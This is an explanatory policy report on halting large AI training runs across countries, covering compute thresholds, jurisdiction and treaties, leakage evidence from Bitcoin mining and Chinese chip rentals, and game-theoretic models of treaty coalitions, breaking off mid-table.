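# Halting AI training across borders: how a global goal differs from a national one

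## What a halt on AI training is, and what changes when it must cover several countries

A halt on AI training is a rule that stops the largest computations companies use to train new AI models, or limits their size. Its proponents fear that more capable AI could do irreversible harm, including, at worst, a permanent loss of human control over the technology. Any government can order a halt within its own borders, but a worldwide halt requires other governments to do the same, and no government can order another to.

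### What a large training run is

In a training run, developers create a model by feeding a program huge amounts of text, images or code, and the program adjusts billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. A language model first goes through pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next fragment of a text. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by teaching it to reason through hard problems. A halt on training does not stop inference, which is running the finished model to answer questions or do tasks.

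A developer needs data, researchers who can design the algorithms, and computing power, or compute. BlueDot Impact's *How could governments help positively influence the trajectory of powerful AI?* describes compute as the easiest of these to govern, because it is physical and sits in large buildings that satellite images usually reveal. Compute consists of specialized chips, and leading projects use tens to hundreds of thousands of them, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI.

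Suppose an invented company, Tarn, wants to train a model on 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At the 2022 launch price of $34,000 each, the chips would cost $3.4 billion. An AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, so the run would need about 100 megawatts of electricity, not counting cooling. This is still a modest project by the standards of late 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the largest known data centre has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents (a unit that converts chips of all kinds into a number of H100s), enough for fifteen runs like Tarn's.

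Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, each of them a single addition or multiplication. The total is the number of chips, times the speed of each, times the share of that speed that the run achieves in practice, times the duration. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. If Tarn achieves 40% of that for 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds, the sum comes out as follows:

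100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4, a 2025 model, with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so Tarn's run would have been close to the frontier in 2025 and, if the trend has held, well behind it a year later.

FLOPS, a confusingly similar unit, measures operations per second. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) uses FLOP for the work that goes into a model and FLOPS for the speed of the machine. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) mistakenly gives the European Union's threshold for risky models in operations per second, although the law counts total operations. This mistake would matter in a halt, because Tarn could satisfy a limit on speed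 by using fewer chips for longer and end up with the same model. The usual figures for training compute also cover only the final run, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* makes explicit, and leave out the experiments that lead up to it.

### Why most proposals use a compute threshold

Most proposals for a halt set a compute threshold, a number of FLOP or chips above which the rule applies. One reason for using compute is that in many areas of AI, performance on the training objective rises predictably with training compute. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* describes this pattern, known as scaling laws. Compute is also convenient for a regulator because a developer decides roughly how much to use before training begins, an auditor can check the figure afterwards, and it means the same thing at every company.

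An alternative to a compute limit is to test models for dangerous abilities and stop the ones that fail. Al Ramiah and colleagues reject this as the main trigger because a test can only cover dangers that somebody has thought of, whereas a compute limit applies before the model exists. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are less enthusiastic about compute limits. Their ideal agreement might let a project proceed once an international body had approved a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe. They settle for a compute limit because AI safety science is too immature to determine what such an argument should contain.

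Training compute is an imperfect measure of what a model can do. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, which Epoch AI wrote with Google DeepMind staff, gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which scored 77% on a hard science test. GPT-4o, the model Epoch AI believes o1 was built from, had scored 48%, and the additional training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Developers can also train a small model to imitate a large one, or give a finished model better tools, and most existing rules count little or none of that. The paper still considers compute a reasonable way to pick out models that deserve scrutiny. Governments have used it that way so far, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes thresholds as triggers for reporting and evaluation. Setting the threshold too high is more serious in a halt, because it lets a developer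 build a dangerous model, whereas under a reporting rule the regulator only misses some paperwork.

### Pause, ban, cap and pacing

Proposals also differ in what happens above the threshold, and for how long. A pause is temporary. The "pause button" that Al Ramiah and colleagues describe would stop training above a set amount of compute for a time. A ban has no end date, though it may come with conditions for lifting it. The 2025 statement on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks) calls for a ban that lasts until scientists broadly agree that the work can proceed safely and the public strongly supports it. The statement gathered more than 50,000 signatures, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. A cap permits all training below a set ceiling. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, Tarn could go ahead with a run a third as large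 as the one it planned.

All of these are halts, because each forbids some training runs outright. Pacing means deliberately slowing progress without stopping it. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop the tools for pacing. They did not call for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

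### A national goal and a global one

Some goals of stopping Tarn can be achieved by one country alone, just as a ban on smoking in restaurants protects diners in the country that passes it, whatever its neighbours do. If Country A, where Tarn has its headquarters, wants to spare its electricity grid a load of 100 megawatts, it succeeds as soon as the chips are shut down.

Fear of losing control over AI is a different kind of reason for a halt, because a dangerous model would be just as dangerous if somebody trained it elsewhere. Even if Country A stops every large run on its soil, Tarn can still train its model on schedule in Country B, either in its subsidiary's data centre or on chips it has contracted to rent by the hour from a cloud company there. A rival in Country B that has no connection with Tarn and wants to overtake it may also build something equivalent. Economists define leakage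 as the increase abroad divided by the reduction at home that caused it. A ban with 100% leakage achieves nothing towards the global goal, though leakage is irrelevant to the national one.

A single country might manage alone in one situation. Scher and Thiergart observe that the United States could control the most advanced AI development by domestic regulation, "at least in the short term", if it kept its lead through strict export controls on chips and very strong security around its finished models. Even that looks optimistic given the evidence on chip smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's total. Tarn's run needs 100,000. Chips scattered over many sites are harder to use for a single run, but even the low estimate is nearly three times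 what that run needs.

### How far a national ban reaches

Country A can enforce a halt within its borders without Tarn's consent. The legislature passes the ban, a regulator refuses the licence, a court imposes the fine, and the police enter the building if necessary. Bernabei and colleagues still expect resistance to monitoring devices on AI chips, similar to Apple's in 2016, when the FBI demanded its help in opening a suspected terrorist's iPhone. The FBI found another way into the phone before a court could decide whether the government may compel a company to give such help. But within one country, there are courts that can settle such disputes.

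How far Country A's halt reaches beyond its borders depends on its jurisdiction, meaning the territory, people and companies over which it can make and enforce law. Jurisdiction is based mainly on territory, so everyone inside a state's borders, citizen or foreigner, must obey its laws. States also claim jurisdiction over their own nationals, including companies, when they act abroad.

The classic statement of the limits on a state's power abroad is the 1927 *Lotus* judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice. In 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* struck a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight people died. Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch, France protested, and the two governments took the dispute to the court, which found for Turkey. The court held that a state may apply its laws to people, property and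 acts abroad unless a rule of international law prohibits it. But a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless custom or a treaty permits it.

The permissive half of that ruling has lost support. Serdy (2026) writes of near-universal disapproval of the judgment, and lawyers now generally expect a state to show a real link, such as nationality, with the conduct it wants to regulate. Even Judge Loder, who held in *Dissenting Opinion by M. Loder* that no criminal law can have binding effect outside the national territory, accepted that a state may punish its nationals for crimes they commit abroad. The rule against exercising power on foreign soil is not in dispute.

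Country A's position therefore weakens from one of Tarn's options to the next. The cloud contract is the easiest to forbid, because Tarn signs it and is a national of Country A. The subsidiary is a separate company under the law of Country B. Country A can order the parent not to fund or direct the run, but Country B may object and could even forbid the subsidiary to comply. The rival has no link with Country A. Country A might argue that the effects of a dangerous model would reach its territory, much as the court in 1927 gave weight to the collision's effect on a Turkish ship. But it would have difficulty collecting a judgment on those grounds against a company with no staff or property in Country A.

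With all three, it is hard to find out what is going on. Inspecting a data centre is an exercise of state power, so officials from Country A need Country B's permission to enter one there and read the logs. If they went in secretly, they would be breaking the law. Under the 1927 judgment, a treaty can grant this permission.

### What a treaty can and cannot do

A treaty binds only the states that accept it, which are called its parties. In the words of the 1927 judgment, the rules that bind states "emanate from their own free will". If Country B declines to join, other countries cannot bind it by majority vote. There is also no police force with authority over the parties. The closest equivalent is the UN Security Council, where China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States each hold a veto.

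A treaty works through each country's own laws. If Country B promises to prohibit runs above the threshold and its parliament passes a law to do so, its police can then shut down the rival's run, which Country A could not do itself. Al Ramiah and colleagues divide such a regime into governance, enforcement and verification, and compare it with taxation: a tax code sets what people owe, employers withhold the money from wages, and auditors look for cheating. A single state does all three within its own borders, but under a treaty the countries write the rule together, each enforces it at home, and they check one another's compliance.

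That makes the government of Country B responsible for stopping a rival that it may also hope will win. MIRI, which published Scher and Thiergart's work, notes in its *Summary* that some methods for checking states would be excessive for domestic companies, which tend to be less adversarial and less willing to break the law. Scher and Thiergart design for an opponent with a state's money and intelligence services. A regulator who suspects Tarn can call the police, but has no equivalent authority to call if Country B itself is hiding the run.

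Agreement is also slow. Bernabei and colleagues count seven years from the first American proposal for international control of nuclear material, in 1946, to the speech by President Eisenhower that started serious talks. The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency took another three years to negotiate and one more to come into force. At the recent rate of growth, AI training runs would become 125 times larger in the three years it took to negotiate the statute. Bernabei and colleagues also report early resentment from France's AI Commission, which complained that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI would reinforce American dominance by slowing development elsewhere.

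The concentration of the AI industry makes a halt across several countries easier. A single company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, most of them in Taiwan. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), from the United Nations' scientific advisers, infers from the concentration of compute that a system of checks would need the consent of relatively few parties. Country B may well be one of the parties whose consent is needed.

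A government that only wants the chips on its own soil to go quiet can skip much of the work that remains. One that wants no such run anywhere has to do the following:

1. Estimate how much of the work would move abroad, which depends on whether Country B has the chips, the power and the staff to take on Tarn's run.
2. Decide which countries have to take part. Any state that could host 100,000 chips is a candidate.
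3. Decide whether to stop Tarn before Country B has agreed to stop the rival.
4. Write one rule that courts in both countries, working in different languages and legal systems, will apply to the same run in the same way.
5. Check compliance in data centres that foreign inspectors can enter only by consent.
6. Deal with holdouts, the states that could carry out such runs and have not accepted the agreement, and with parties that break it.
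7. Keep the halt effective as better methods allow Tarn, or anyone else, to get the same model from fewer chips.

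## Estimating how much of the work would move abroad

Suppose Country A's halt cuts large-scale training at home by 100 units of compute, and training in other countries rises by 30 units as a result. Leakage, the rise abroad divided by the cut at home, is then 30/100, or 30%, and the world total falls by 70 units instead of 100:

net reduction = reduction at home × (1 − leakage) = 100 × (1 − 0.3) = 70

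The main difficulty is telling how much of the growth in foreign training the ban caused. If foreign training would have grown by 20 units anyway and it grows by 50 after the ban, only 30 count as leakage. Any estimate therefore depends on a guess about what would have happened without the ban, and two analysts with the same data can reach very different estimates because they guessed differently.

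Leakage can exceed 100%, in which case the ban increases total training compute. It can also be negative, if the halt at home slows foreign work as well. Because leakage measures compute rather than the number of training runs, 30 units abroad might be thirty small projects or one model as large as any that Country A stopped. The difference matters a great deal to people who fear a single dangerous model.

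### How training crosses a border

Tarn's most obvious response to a halt is to shift its headquarters to Country B or build there through its subsidiary. A government can make this harder with a rule that applies to the company wherever it operates. American export controls work this way. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, confirms that exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever its data centre is. A Chinese company has to change its ownership, not just its address, to escape this requirement, which dates from November 2023.

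Tarn can also stay where it is and rent chips in Country B. Its engineers can start the run, monitor it and download the finished model remotely. If the training data is too bulky to send over the internet, someone can carry it there. Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data to build AI models in data centres there.

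Foreign rivals may expand even if Tarn fully obeys the halt. Customers who want a better model than Tarn can offer will look elsewhere, investors will follow them, and a government outside the halt may subsidise its own companies to help them catch up. MIRI, which advocates an international halt, expects that if the leading country stopped alone, the country in second place would catch up and carry on.

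If Tarn cancels an order for 100,000 chips, the manufacturer will look for another buyer, perhaps at a lower price. Climate economists know this effect from oil, where the price falls when some countries burn less, and others then burn more. The effect could be weak for AI chips, because a halt on training leaves inference legal and Tarn may want the chips for that. But manufacturers do sell hardware wherever people will buy it. Reuters' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* (2025) reports that China supplied 2.8% of revenue in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024 for Canaan, the world's second-largest maker of Bitcoin-mining machines, although mining was illegal in China throughout. Canaan's explanation includes higher Bitcoin prices, a softer official attitude in China, and American tariff uncertainty, which disrupted its sales in the United States.

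Researchers may emigrate too. MIRI argues that few people can advance frontier AI, so even a handful of them moving could make a large difference to a country that had lacked such people. Its proposed treaty would forbid citizens of member countries to fund, teach or staff banned research anywhere, and would pay former developers to do safer work, which would also make them more expensive to recruit. MIRI's argument is a prediction without data behind it. AI researchers do often move between countries. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked researchers with papers at a leading AI conference, found that about 42% of top researchers worked outside their home country in 2022, down from about 55% in 2019. But those people moved for jobs and doctorates. Nobody knows how many would move to escape a ban, and some would not need to because they could work with colleagues abroad using rented chips and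 video calls.

### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

In June 2021 China shut down its Bitcoin mining industry, then the world's largest. Miners run specialised computers that compete to solve puzzles by guessing, and the winners receive newly issued coins. Mining's total computing power, or hashrate, is the number of guesses all these machines make per second. It is measured in exahashes per second (EH/s), and one exahash is a billion billion guesses. No other government has closed so large a computing industry so abruptly, and researchers at Cambridge were tracking where the machines were.

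| Share of world Bitcoin mining | September 2019 | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 75.5% | 46% | 0% | 21.1% |
| United States | 4.1% | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 1.4% | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |

Rauchs's *Geographic shift* (2021) reports that world hashrate fell by 38% in June, roughly China's share just before the crackdown, then recovered by 20% over July and August. Foreign machines had therefore replaced either about a third or about half of the loss in two months, depending on whether the 20% refers to the level after or before the fall. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reports that hashrate rose from a low of 57 EH/s on 27 June to 194 EH/s on 21 December, close to its level before the ban, and reached a record 248 EH/s in February 2022.

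Some of that recovery took place inside China. If world mining before the ban was 100 units, China had about 38 and the rest of the world 62. Around the new year, the total was back near 100, with China at about 21 and the rest of the world at 79. The ban had removed only 17 units from China, and the rest of the world had added 17, so leakage was about 100%.

That figure probably overstates the ban's effect, because some of the growth abroad after the ban would have happened anyway. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) shows that China's share had dropped by almost 30 percentage points before the crackdown, while the United States and Kazakhstan were already gaining. American hashrate rose from 16 to 26 EH/s in the first half of 2021.

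The locations are also uncertain. In the first release, they came from four mining pools (groups of miners who share their winnings) that together had about 37% of the world's hashrate, and a miner can disguise their location with a foreign internet address. China's reported share rose from zero in August to 22% in September, faster than anyone could have built hidden sites on that scale. Cambridge Judge Business School suspects that many miners had never stopped and had disguised where they were. If so, some of the machines that seemed to be in other countries in August were in China. The world total does not have this problem, because analysts infer it from how fast the network solves its puzzles.

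Bitcoin mining also rewards expansion abroad in a way that AI does not. The network issues a roughly fixed number of coins a day, however many machines compete for them. Once it had adjusted to the loss of 38% of its capacity, each remaining machine earned about 1.6 times as many coins as before (1 divided by 0.62), so every miner outside China had an immediate reason to plug in any available hardware. Tarn's rivals would gain customers from a halt, but no mechanism would automatically divide Tarn's revenue among them.

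Not every host country kept the mining it gained. Kazakhstan's mining peaked at 27 EH/s in October 2021. Repeated power cuts and a week-long internet shutdown then forced miners to suspend operations, and the government raised taxes and began to pursue unregistered sites. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026), which uses a different data series, puts Kazakhstan outside the top ten in the third quarter of 2026. China is still third, with 12.2% of the world total, five years into its ban. Miners keep returning to Xinjiang for cheap power that the region cannot export, and Reuters adds that some indebted local governments had overbuilt data centres and had spare capacity.

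China gave financial stability and energy conservation as its reasons for banning Bitcoin mining. Those are national goals, which a country can meet even if the mining moves abroad. But the ban may have increased carbon emissions, which are a global problem. Cambridge Judge Business School cites research suggesting that the ban worsened Bitcoin's environmental footprint. If so, leakage measured in carbon was above 100%.

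### Singapore's moratorium and the growth of Johor

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, when its existing ones were using about 7% of its electricity. It lifted the moratorium in January 2022 and replaced it with a tight quota, awarding about 80 megawatts to four operators in 2023. By then, developers had turned to Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait, which offered cheaper land and power and could still serve customers in Singapore. The market-research firm DC Byte put Johor's capacity at about 10 megawatts in 2021 and more than 1,300 in 2024, although the later figure includes sites still under construction or only planned.

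Singapore's existing data centres kept running, but growth moved abroad. A halt on training would probably follow the same pattern, since each new generation of models needs bigger sites than the last. It is less clear how much of Johor's growth the moratorium caused, because most of it came after 2022, when Singapore had slightly reopened. The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) attributes the boom in both places to Chinese demand, which the moratorium did not cause.

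### Chinese companies and rented chips

That demand came from American export controls, which deny Chinese companies the best AI chips. Unlike a halt, the controls restrict hardware and leave training legal. But they provide the best available evidence of how AI developers behave when a government tries to stop them from training at home on the chips they want.

Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, went abroad for chips. They typically lease capacity in south-east Asian data centres that non-Chinese companies own and operate, according to The Irish Times. "It's all legally compliant," one Singapore operator told the newspaper. The Biden administration had written a rule that would have closed this loophole, but the next administration scrapped it. Over the same year, the two companies' models, Qwen and Doubao, became some of the best in the world.

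The deals then grew. w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026), which relies on the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources, describes a plan for a cloud company called Aolani to buy the chips for ByteDance to use. Aolani's existing hardware was worth about $100 million, so one foreign customer would have increased its value about 25-fold. By Nvidia's specifications, a B200 does a little over twice the work of an H100, so the cluster would equal roughly 80,000 H100s and could complete Tarn's 90-day run in less than four months.

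In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring permits to keep American chips from moving on to other countries. As The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* (2026) explains, ByteDance's chips would never leave the country, so a check on physical transfers would not catch them. The American rules had the same weakness. They controlled where chips could go, and China could get around them by "simply renting what they can't buy", as Congressman Josh Gottheimer put it in IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

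The US government was slow to respond. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department regulate remote use of controlled chips. At the time, the department did not treat cloud computing as an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill was still not law in November, when International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026) reported that Chinese companies were hurrying to secure foreign computing capacity before a crackdown. If governments debated a halt in public for a year, Tarn would have the same warning.

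On 16 November 2026 the department used its existing powers to issue a new rule, which took effect three days later. Political pressure had risen sharply that month, partly over Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips (McQue, 2026, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in any data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, in another country under an American arms embargo, or in Macau. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts many American-owned buyers.

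Three years passed between the rule that applied to Chinese companies abroad and the rule that covered their rentals. It is too early to know how well the new rule works, and much will depend on what counts as "significant". The United States can try to control rentals because the chips are American technology, and a data centre operator in Johor who wants more of them has to accept American conditions. If Country A has no such leverage, it can forbid Tarn to rent abroad, but it has little power over the foreign operators who would rent to Tarn.

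These reports show that large, well-known companies will train abroad, openly and at a cost of billions, when the law permits it. They don't yield a leakage rate, because they describe individual deals and the calculation would also require knowing how much training Chinese companies would have done at home with unrestricted chips.

### Why data centres move slowly and contracts quickly

Few kinds of industrial equipment are easier to move than mining machines. Each works alone and needs little more than electricity and a modest internet connection, so a miner can split a thousand of them among ten sheds without losing income. Many Chinese miners had been moving theirs twice a year to follow cheap power, so they already had experience relocating when the ban came. Rauchs found that during the 2020 rainy season, as Sichuan's hydroelectric dams filled, the province's share of Chinese mining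 rose from 14.9% to 61.1%, while Xinjiang's fell from 55.1% to 9.6%.

The chips in a training run constantly exchange results, so they normally have to be close together on a very fast network, with heavy-duty cooling and an uninterrupted electricity supply. ChinaTechNews.com's *The Last Cheap Watt* (2026) contrasts cryptocurrency miners, who could set up wherever there was spare power, with AI data centres, which have contracted customers and must stay online. Miners can also switch off instantly when the grid is short of power, which AI sites cannot yet do, according to an industry executive whom Philpot quotes.

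Tarn's main difficulty would be finding a building in Country B with 100 megawatts of power. Moving the chips would be easier. In servers of eight, 100,000 H100s weigh around 1,600 tonnes, which a dozen or so large cargo planes could carry if Country A's customs officers let them leave. But new grid connections and transformers often take years. The fastest well-known project on this scale is xAI's Colossus in Memphis, where the company installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in 122 days in 2024. It used an empty factory and brought in gas turbines because the grid could not supply enough power in time. Few companies could repeat that in a foreign country with their own government trying to stop them.

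Converting old Bitcoin mines can be a faster way to set up AI data centers abroad, because the mines already have land and a grid connection. The buildings usually need extensive work before they can house AI chips. Publicly listed mining companies have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and related computing, by Philpot's count. Paraguay, the United Arab Emirates, Oman and Ethiopia are among the ten largest Bitcoin mining countries.

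New chips are a tighter constraint. Besides TSMC's dominance in fabrication, MIRI notes that the designs are mostly American, the lithography machines come only from the Dutch company ASML, and the fast memory comes mainly from three Korean and American suppliers. If the countries that control these steps join a halt and restrict exports, Country B has only the chips it already owns, which will wear out and become outdated. If Country A halts alone, those restrictions won't be in place, and Tarn's rival can order more chips.

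Renting chips abroad avoids the wait for power, buildings and new chips, but it is limited by the capacity that already exists there, most of which is in use. Much of that capacity is used for inference, though, and a cloud company can switch suitable chips to training if a customer pays enough. Country A's halt may even help free them, because it stops Tarn from training on its own chips but still allows inference on them. Tarn could offer to serve the cloud company's inference customers from Country A and use the company's chips in Country B for its training run. Training would then move abroad without any chips crossing the border. The swap would not work everywhere, because chips and networks set up for inference do not always suit a large run, and some customers need their data kept in their own country.

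### The case that relocation is overstated

People have predicted for decades that climate policy would drive heavy industry abroad, but the observed effect has been small. The predictions come largely from economic models. *Would Border Carbon Adjustments Prevent Carbon Leakage and Heavy Industry Competitiveness Losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2014) pooled 25 studies, most of them simulations of the whole economy. Without trade measures to prevent leakage, estimates of it typically ranged from 5% to 25% and averaged 14%. Such estimates depend heavily on the models' assumptions. *Climate Change Policy, Market Structure, and Carbon Leakage* (Babiker, 2005) obtained rates of up to 130% from a model in which energy-intensive industries could relocate much more freely.

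Studies of what companies and countries actually did are less alarming. *Searching for Carbon Leaks in Multinational Companies* (Dechezleprêtre et al., 2022) examined the emissions that 1,122 multinationals reported by region from 2007 to 2014. It found no evidence that the European Union's carbon market had pushed emissions out of Europe, even though these companies already had sites elsewhere and could have shifted production easily. *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2015), however, found from trade data that countries with binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, imported about 8% more carbon, in the form of goods, from countries without targets. The 8% measures the change in carbon imports, not the leakage rate.

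An AI data centre, like a steelworks, is expensive, heavy and dependent on a large power supply, so the carbon evidence is a fair reason to doubt that Tarn would quickly rebuild abroad. It is much weaker evidence about a ban. European companies could stay where they were and pay the carbon price, which was below 20 euros a tonne for most of the period, and many received free permits. Neither Tarn under a halt nor China's miners under their ban could pay to continue, and within six months the rest of the world had made up for whatever mining really left China. The carbon studies also have no equivalent of renting, since Tarn could rent computing power abroad by the hour and download the trained model, while a steelmaker could not do the same with a foreign furnace.

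Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that AI knowledge spreads so readily that a leader who speeds up also speeds up its competitors. OpenAI revealed little about how its first reasoning model, o1, worked when it released the model in September 2024. But the release showed that the approach could succeed, and the Chinese company DeepSeek matched it with R1 four months later. Rivals also train their models on the leader's outputs. Anthropic has documented campaigns by three Chinese companies that involved more than 16 million exchanges through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Arbel and Tokson are arguing against racing and do not estimate the effects of a halt, but their reasoning applies to one. If Tarn stops, its rival in Country B has nothing new to copy and may slow down as well, so leakage through this channel could be negative.

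That is plausible for a follower that depends heavily on the leader, and it deserves more weight than it usually gets. It hasn't really been tested, because no leading country has stopped. But there are also reasons to expect only a modest effect. Everything Tarn had published or demonstrated before the halt would remain available. Chinese companies also invent methods of their own, and Arbel and Tokson mention that Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had built R1. ByteDance's plan to use $2.5 billion worth of chips in Malaysia suggests that it can't get what it needs by copying. Copying also affects a rival's progress more than its use of compute. A rival with nothing to imitate might progress more slowly but still do as many large training runs, or more, while it searches for ideas.

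The evidence therefore supports a low estimate for physical relocation in the first year or so and a much higher one for renting, limited by how many foreign chips their owners would switch to training. As an invented example, suppose Country A's halt stops ten runs of Tarn's size every three months. Country B has the equivalent of 400,000 H100s, nearly all used for inference, and their owners would switch a quarter of them to training at the right price. That is enough for one run at a time, so leakage starts at 10%. Eighteen months later, Country B opens new sites with another 200,000 chips for training, and leakage rises to 30%. Country A can reduce leakage by forbidding Tarn to rent abroad, unless a rival in Country B takes the same chips. Even at 10% leakage, someone in Country B trains a model as large as Tarn's within the first three months.

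## Deciding which countries have to take part

How much that one foreign model matters depends on the harm governments want to prevent. Some harms grow with the total amount of training in the world, so halting half of it brings roughly half the benefit. Other harms can result from a single training run anywhere, so a halt that covers 90% of the world's compute may still fail to prevent them.

### Total effort and weakest links

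Carbon emissions are the standard example of a total-effort problem. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount wherever it comes from. If the countries responsible for 60% of emissions eliminate theirs, and none of those emissions move to other countries, the world is 60% of the way to zero.

Smallpox, by contrast, had to be eliminated in every country, because it could spread again from any country where it survived. Until then, even countries that had been free of it for decades had to guard against it. Everyone wanted to stop vaccinating, but that became safe only after Somalia recorded the last natural case in 1977. Economists call this a weakest-link problem because the result depends on the participant who does least.

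AI poses both additive and weakest-link risks. The electricity use and emissions of data centres add up across countries. The speed at which AI disrupts jobs is roughly additive too, because fewer large training runs mean fewer and later improvements for employers to adopt. But a model that could help an amateur make a dangerous virus is a weakest-link risk if its developer publishes the weights, the internal numbers that make up the model. Anyone can then download a copy, and no government can recall it. Supporters of a halt usually consider loss of control a weakest-link risk as well.

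That classification is less certain than it sounds. Suppose each run of Tarn's size has an independent 1% chance of causing disaster. The combined chance for ten runs is about 9.6%, and a halt that leaves only three of them lowers it to about 3%. Partial membership then helps almost in proportion, as it does with carbon. Suppose instead that models are safe up to some level of ability and almost certainly disastrous beyond it. A halt that leaves out one capable developer then changes only who causes the disaster and when, though the delay might still be worth a lot if researchers used it to make the technology safer. The case for near-complete membership depends on the second assumption, and nobody knows which of the two is closer to the truth.

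### Why voluntary coalitions tend to be small

Since no government can force another into a treaty, an agreement lasts only if each member does better inside it than outside. Economists call such an agreement self-enforcing. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, concluded that these treaties achieve little when many countries share the protected resource.

The reason is easiest to see in the simpler model of Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*. It is a prisoner's dilemma with any number of players: each does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, yet all would be better off if all cooperated. Applied to AI, each country either halts or carries on. Halting costs a country *c*, for instance in lost revenue, and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of *b*. Because *b* is smaller than *c*, no country gains by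 halting alone. If *k* countries halt, the payoffs are:

each member: *kb* − *c*

each outsider: *kb*

Countries first decide whether to join. The members then decide together whether to halt, and they do so only if it leaves them no worse off than if nobody halted, which means that *kb* must be at least *c*. With *c* = 5, *b* = 2 and ten countries, the payoffs for different numbers of halting countries look like this:

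| Countries that halt | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 10 | 15 | none left |

Two members would each lose 1 by halting, so they would not halt. Three members each gain 1, and none of them wants to leave, because the remaining two would then give up and everyone would get zero. With four members, each has a reason to leave, because the other three would keep halting. The leaver would save the cost of 5 and lose a benefit of only 2, ending up with 6 instead of 3. For the same reason, no outsider wants to become the fourth member.

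The size of the stable coalition is therefore the smallest whole number that is at least *c*/*b*. Here *c*/*b* is 2.5, so three countries join, and three would still join if there were 200 countries in the world. If all ten countries halted, they would gain 150 in total. Under the stable agreement they gain 45, and the seven outsiders get 42 of that.

Larger coalitions are possible when each country's restraint is worth less to the others. If *b* falls to 0.6, *c*/*b* is about 8.3 and nine of the ten countries join, but each member gains only 0.4. Barrett concludes that even 200 countries can be a "small" number for some problems. This is less encouraging than it seems, because in this model a coalition that large forms only when its members barely gain from it.

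The threat that holds the three members together is also awkward to carry out. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* explains that a coalition that reduces its efforts when a member leaves harms itself as well as the deserter. Other versions of the model produce similarly small coalitions. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) cites a result from Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis that at most four countries join when costs and benefits are quadratic, a common assumption in this literature.

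All of these results treat countries as identical, which is far from true for AI. *Model of an International Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations* (2010), which applies the theory to debris in orbit, notes that differences in costs and benefits may allow larger coalitions. That could help a halt, because restraint by a country with most of the world's chips matters far more than restraint by a country with none. But the extra members may not add much. Pavlova and de Zeeuw, whose work the 2026 paper also summarises, found that large coalitions of unequal countries are stable only if they include countries that contribute little. Many governments could sign a ban on 100,000-chip training runs without giving anything up, because nobody in their territory could carry one out, so the number of signatories would be a poor measure of how much training the agreement had stopped.

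### When each country wants to stop if the others do

The temptation to stay outside comes from the fact that an outsider enjoys the benefit anyway. In a weakest-link problem, it does not. Suppose that halting still costs 5, but each country now gets 20 if every capable country halts and nothing if even one carries on. With two capable countries, the payoffs are:

| | Country B halts | Country B carries on |
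|---|---|---|
| Country A halts | 15 each | A loses 5, B gets 0 |
| Country A carries on | A gets 0, B loses 5 | 0 each |

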